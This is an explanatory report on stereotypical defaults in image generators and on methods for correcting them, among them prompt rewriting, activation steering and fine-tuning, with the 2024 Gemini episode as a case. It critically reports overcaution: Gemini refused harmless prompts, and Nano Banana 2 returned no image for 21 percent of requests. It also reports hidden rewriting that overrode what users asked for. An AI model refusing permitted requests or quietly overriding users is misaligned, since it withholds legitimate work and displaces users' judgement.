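A few similar pictures can change people's estimates, although the sceptic is right that one picture proves little. The absence of complaints is also not good evidence of safety. Native students felt worse after seeing characters they described in positive terms, and Gao's participants kept choosing stereotypes that they considered harmless.

Nobody has proved that generated pictures change beliefs for more than a short time, or that they do more damage than the films and photographs they imitate. No study described here measured how generated pictures of Native Americans affect Native viewers. An experiment could show one group of Native students ordinary generated pictures of Native people at work, another a more varied set, and a third pictures of landscapes. All three groups would read the same neutral text, and researchers would measure their self-esteem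 and career goals immediately and again some weeks later.

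## Can the assumptions be corrected?

Developers have several techniques that work well for changing the mix of genders and skin tones in generated pictures, but there is much less evidence that these techniques change what people wear, how they pose or what their homes look like. Before using any technique, someone has to decide what the corrected pictures should show.

### How many nurses should be men?

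Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew men in only 0.7 percent of 1,000 pictures of "a nurse", as Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) report in *EquiSteer*. Few people would defend that figure, but there are at least four ways to choose a better one:

- Equal shares: half of the nurses are men. This needs no statistics, but it overstates the number of men in nursing almost everywhere.
- The actual workforce: women make up nearly nine in ten registered nurses in US labour statistics, so a little over one picture in ten shows a man.
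- The user's own country: the share follows the local workforce, which goes wrong when a user in Finland is illustrating a story set in Brazil.
- The user's purpose: a campaign to recruit men might need only male nurses, while a drama set in a Victorian hospital might need only women.

Real proportions, the most popular choice in the survey by Sim and colleagues, are a poor target for some prompts. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that lets users choose equal shares, real statistics or shares of their own. For "a person suspected of a crime", the system aims for equal shares of six skin types. It does not use arrest records, because these partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. For "a smiling person", no suitable statistics exist.

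All these targets except the user's purpose describe sets of pictures, so no single picture can meet them. A picture of one nurse shows either a man or a woman. If a generator matches a workforce in which one nurse in ten is a man, a user who asks for four pictures will still see no men about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). Even if the generator shows men and women equally often, all four nurses will have the same gender in one set out of eight. Users therefore can't tell from a few pictures whether a correction has worked.

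### Changing what the model learns

The training data is the earliest place to correct the assumptions. If more captions identified Native Americans in everyday clothes, the model would associate the name less strongly with ceremonial dress. In the invented example used earlier to explain guidance, 99 percent of the generated pictures had feathers. Suppose the pictures without feathers were ten times as likely as before to have the caption "Native American". Feathers would then appear in about 9 percent of the training pictures with that caption, but in 50 percent of the generated pictures. Better captions would help a great deal, but guidance would undo part of the improvement.

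Retraining a large model is expensive, and some cultures have few pictures online. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) reports that training on a large collection about one culture, as was done for Japanese Stable Diffusion, has generally worked but is hard to repeat for underrepresented cultures.

Fine-tuning is cheaper than training a new model because it continues the training of an existing one on a much smaller set of pictures. *SCoFT* (2024) used pictures that researchers collected with communities, and treated the original model's biases as examples of what to move away from. In a study, 51 participants from five countries judged the fine-tuned model's pictures to be more culturally relevant and less stereotypical than those of ordinary Stable Diffusion. This approach takes up the communities' time, and they may lose control over the pictures they contribute.

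Developers can fine-tune a model on generated pictures of deliberately varied people instead of collecting photographs, as in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023). Users consistently preferred the fine-tuned models' pictures to those of the original models. But if the generator that supplies the training pictures shows Indigenous people in feathers, the new training set will repeat that stereotype.

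### Steering the picture as it forms

Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the model unchanged and pushes each picture towards a chosen gender while the model removes noise. EquiSteer, a successor from Gaintseva's team, is more precise. The team first recorded how the model's internal activity differed between prompts with and without an attribute, which gave them a direction for "male" and another for "female". For a prompt such as "a nurse", EquiSteer picks a gender at random, removes any existing signal in either direction and adds the signal for the chosen gender.

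Share of the rarer gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Gaintseva and colleagues:

| Prompt | Unchanged | Fair Diffusion | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO (women) | 3.0% | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| Pilot (women) | 15.0% | 73.9% | 41.6% |
| Teacher (men) | 22.2% | 20.5% | 42.1% |
| Nurse (men) | 0.7% | 16.2% | 43.2% |

Across eight professions, the average distance from an even gender split fell from 40 percentage points to 17 with Fair Diffusion and 5 with EquiSteer. EquiSteer also checks whether the prompt names a gender and, if so, does not adjust the picture. More than 99 percent of the pictures from such prompts kept the requested gender. CLIP labelled the pictures, so some of these figures may be slightly off.

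The team also used equal shares for age and body type. That would make a third of all pilots elderly, which matches no real workforce. But steering can also target unequal shares. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) demonstrates a target of 70 percent men and 30 percent women.

Most of these methods need access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed product can't use them. *FairImagen* (2025), which edits the prompt's embedding, has the same limitation. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) steers each person in a group picture separately, which raised the time per picture from 7.8 seconds to between 12.3 and 16.8.

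### Rewriting the prompt

Rewriting works with closed products too. The system that Nizam and Davis built turns "a doctor" into several prompts, such as a doctor with light, medium or dark skin, and divides the pictures among them according to the target. The researchers measured the remaining error by squaring the gap for each skin-tone group and adding the results:

error = sum of (observed share − target share)²

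When the target was one third light, one third medium and one third dark skin, the average error for 30 occupations fell from 0.129 to 0.030 in one version of Stable Diffusion. In images of high-status jobs, the share of people with the two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2 percent to 30 percent. The language model added only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for each new prompt.

An older method that adds fixed demographic phrases overshot badly, giving dark skin to 78 percent of the people in high-status jobs. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions often mention dark skin but seldom light skin, so only the dark-skin phrase has much effect. They did not check whether their own added words also changed clothes, settings or expressions. This is a serious gap, because naming a group is what brings in a visual stereotype.

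A general instruction to avoid stereotypes works less well. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts with such an instruction, then scored each picture from 0 to 100. Pictures that no longer fitted the original prompt scored zero, and the others scored higher the less stereotypical they looked. Rewriting lowered the average from 27.4 to 26.6 because more pictures stopped fitting the prompt. When the researchers told the language model which stereotype to avoid, the average rose to 36.0. A different judge model found less stereotyping in a sample of those pictures but no significant improvement in the combined score.

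Real users won't supply a list of stereotypes, so Park and colleagues have the generator's language model identify those a prompt might evoke. The model then writes itself a new instruction that preserves whatever the user specified. For prompts that named only an occupation, the average similarity between pictures fell from 0.87 to 0.74 in SANA 1.5, but only from 0.90 to 0.86 in Qwen-Image. Generation took 23 percent longer in SANA and 5 percent longer in Qwen-Image.

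### Asking or offering a choice

A system could also ask the user about details missing from a request. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do this. During training, a simulated user had the full description, and the model received a reward for each missing detail it recovered.

The team then gave 76 people photographs to recreate. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, and their answers improved the picture's similarity to the photograph by 0.016 instead of 0.009. Each picture still took more than seven minutes. The experiment did not measure stereotypes, and participants had a photograph in front of them, whereas someone who types "a nurse" may not have thought about the nurse's age.

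Choosing the right question to ask the user is especially difficult for cultural assumptions. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) recommends asking about whatever the system is most uncertain about, such as the breed of a rabbit. A system that almost always draws nurses as women may not be uncertain about their gender, in which case it would never ask about it.

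Offering a varied set of pictures requires less effort from the user, and it reduced stereotypical choices in experiments by Gao, Xia and Zhong. ChatGPT's thinking mode can already make several pictures from one prompt, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). A developer could make sure that a set of four nurses includes two men, but each extra picture takes computing time, and four can't cover every variation. The categories Gaintseva's team used for gender, race, age and body type alone give 90 combinations (2 × 5 × 3 × 3).

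### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known attempt at correction failed within weeks. At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app, using the Imagen 2 model. Senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. He reasoned that users around the world who asked for football players or someone walking a dog probably didn't want people of only one ethnicity.

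Users soon found that Gemini also applied this variety to history. Gizmodo (2024) reported that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described pictures that often played down or left out white people. In *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, Morris (2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke". On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

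Raghavan published his explanation the next day and described two failures. The tuning had not accounted for prompts that should clearly not produce a range of people. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. He did not say whether the tuning had changed the model itself, the users' prompts or both.

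DALL·E 3's version of the same idea was easier to see. When Baum and Validasenor asked for "a group of rich people" in spring 2024, the system rewrote the request as "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people". It did not add "diverse" when the prompt left out "a group of". Meta had also drawn criticism for racially diverse pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

### When variety is wrong

A rule that adds variety to every picture fails when the prompt already implies who should appear. "A German soldier in 1943" mentions no race, but the army and the date rule out most of the people a generator could draw. A system that only checks whether the prompt names an attribute, as EquiSteer does, might still make this mistake, because "Viking" doesn't name a race either, and recognizing what it implies takes some knowledge of history.

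*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI tested its image generators on prompts with a predictable answer, such as "The founding fathers". The people drawn matched expectations 92 percent of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97 percent for GPT-4o's built-in image generator. None of these prompts called for variety. A prompt for a street in Tokyo is harder, because the image should show some variety but not as much as possible.

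### Different people, same clothes

Adding variety can change who appears without changing anything else. Slightly fewer than half of DALL·E 3's pictures of "a group of rich people" showed a range of skin tones. But the rewritten prompt that specified a diverse group also specified evening gowns, suits, tuxedos and a mansion. Counting skin tones would show an improvement, even though the picture still showed wealth in the same way.

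Researchers often aim to change the people in an image without changing their clothes or the background. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* counts this as a success. That is sensible if a nurse's uniform is correct and only the nurse's gender needs to vary. It doesn't help when an image shows an Indigenous office worker in feathers, because the clothes are the mistake. Showing equal numbers of men and women also wouldn't remove a difference in how they smile or tilt their heads.

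### Does a more specific prompt help?

Common advice is to describe exactly what you want. This often overrides a default, since a user who wants an older woman can ask for one, but it works less well when the request goes against a stereotype.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a prompt can override a stereotype by comparing prompts that left a feature open, asked for the stereotype, or asked for its opposite. When all three pictures Qwen-Image drew for the open prompt showed the stereotype, the model followed 97 percent of requests for the stereotype but only 54 percent of requests for the opposite. In 31 percent of the pictures that should have shown the opposite, it drew the stereotype anyway. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every picture the team sampled.

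The team selected these scenes for their strong defaults, so the success rate for most specific prompts is probably higher. Some failures had little to do with stereotypes. In scenes where none of the pictures for the open prompt showed the stereotype, each kind of request still succeeded only about 38 percent of the time. The team ran this comparison on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, not on the newest commercial models.

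Naming one feature in a prompt can also make others more uniform. When Park and colleagues added a single attribute to prompts about occupations, bias in the remaining attributes increased. The prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, so a user who wanted a Black woman would have to specify race too.

The advice also puts the extra work on the people whom the default leaves out. In *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, Snyder reports that many women who had ChatGPT draw them at work got pictures of men. When asked why, ChatGPT often called its choices "neutral". A woman has to notice the problem and add her gender to the prompt, which a man who matches the default doesn't need to do. Effort also has limits, since participants in the study by Pranav M R and colleagues typically wrote 74 words with the photograph in view and still left out details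 that the model's questions could recover.

### What companies say and what 2026 tests show

OpenAI's most detailed statement on defaults is the 2025 addendum, which says that there may be no single correct mix of people and that the company's choices may not match the population of any particular region. OpenAI wants the model to show a relevant range of possibilities and eventually to adapt images from open prompts to the user's location. If a user specifies who should appear, the company expects the model to comply, even when the result is historically inaccurate.

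The addendum also reports that, for prompts about one person, 79 percent of the people in GPT-4o's pictures were men, down from 86 percent for DALL·E 3, and 67 percent were white, down from 90 percent. But 54 percent of these prompts produced the same gender all 20 times. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples in a later stage of training.

The system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, published in April and September 2026, contain no comparable figures. OpenAI reports how often the 2.5 models produced forbidden content, but not what kinds of people they depict when the prompt doesn't specify. The company has also moved towards giving users more freedom. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour there, argued that OpenAI employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Her argument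 concerned restrictions on content and doesn't settle what the model should draw when a user has expressed no preference.

Google's latest published policy on defaults appears to be Raghavan's, in which he promised a range of people for open prompts and accuracy for specific ones.

Tests from 2026 show that strong defaults remain, and not only for gender. On the scenes that Dai and colleagues selected, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16 on a stereotyping scale from 0 to 5. Both drew a white couple when asked for a bride beside a groom at an outdoor wedding. Nano Banana 2 also returned no picture for 21 percent of the requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions. The study doesn't establish why, but the result resembles the excessive caution that Google described in 2024.

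### Too little or too much?

Critics who say companies do too little have good evidence. The defaults persist in 2026, OpenAI doesn't report them in its recent system cards, and users can rarely see what a company has added to their prompts. Technical difficulty is only a partial excuse, since researchers have greatly reduced gender imbalances in open models without retraining them.

Critics who say that companies override their users have a strong case too. Asking for Vikings is reasonable, and a company that secretly changes the request replaces the user's judgement with its own. Hidden rewriting can also add stereotypes the user never wanted, and even well-meant changes can be hard to notice or undo.

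The two complaints mostly concern different prompts. A generator could vary the gender of nurses when a prompt doesn't specify it and still draw a white veterinarian or a Black teacher when a prompt asks for one. The failed request for a woman mover fits both complaints, because the model produced a stereotype instead of what the user requested.

Letting users see and change the target would partly answer each complaint. Nizam and Davis record the target, its sources and the language model's confidence for every prompt, so that others can check them. They also warn that a user could set a target that excludes a group entirely. A company that offers this control would still have to choose a default, and many users would probably never change it.
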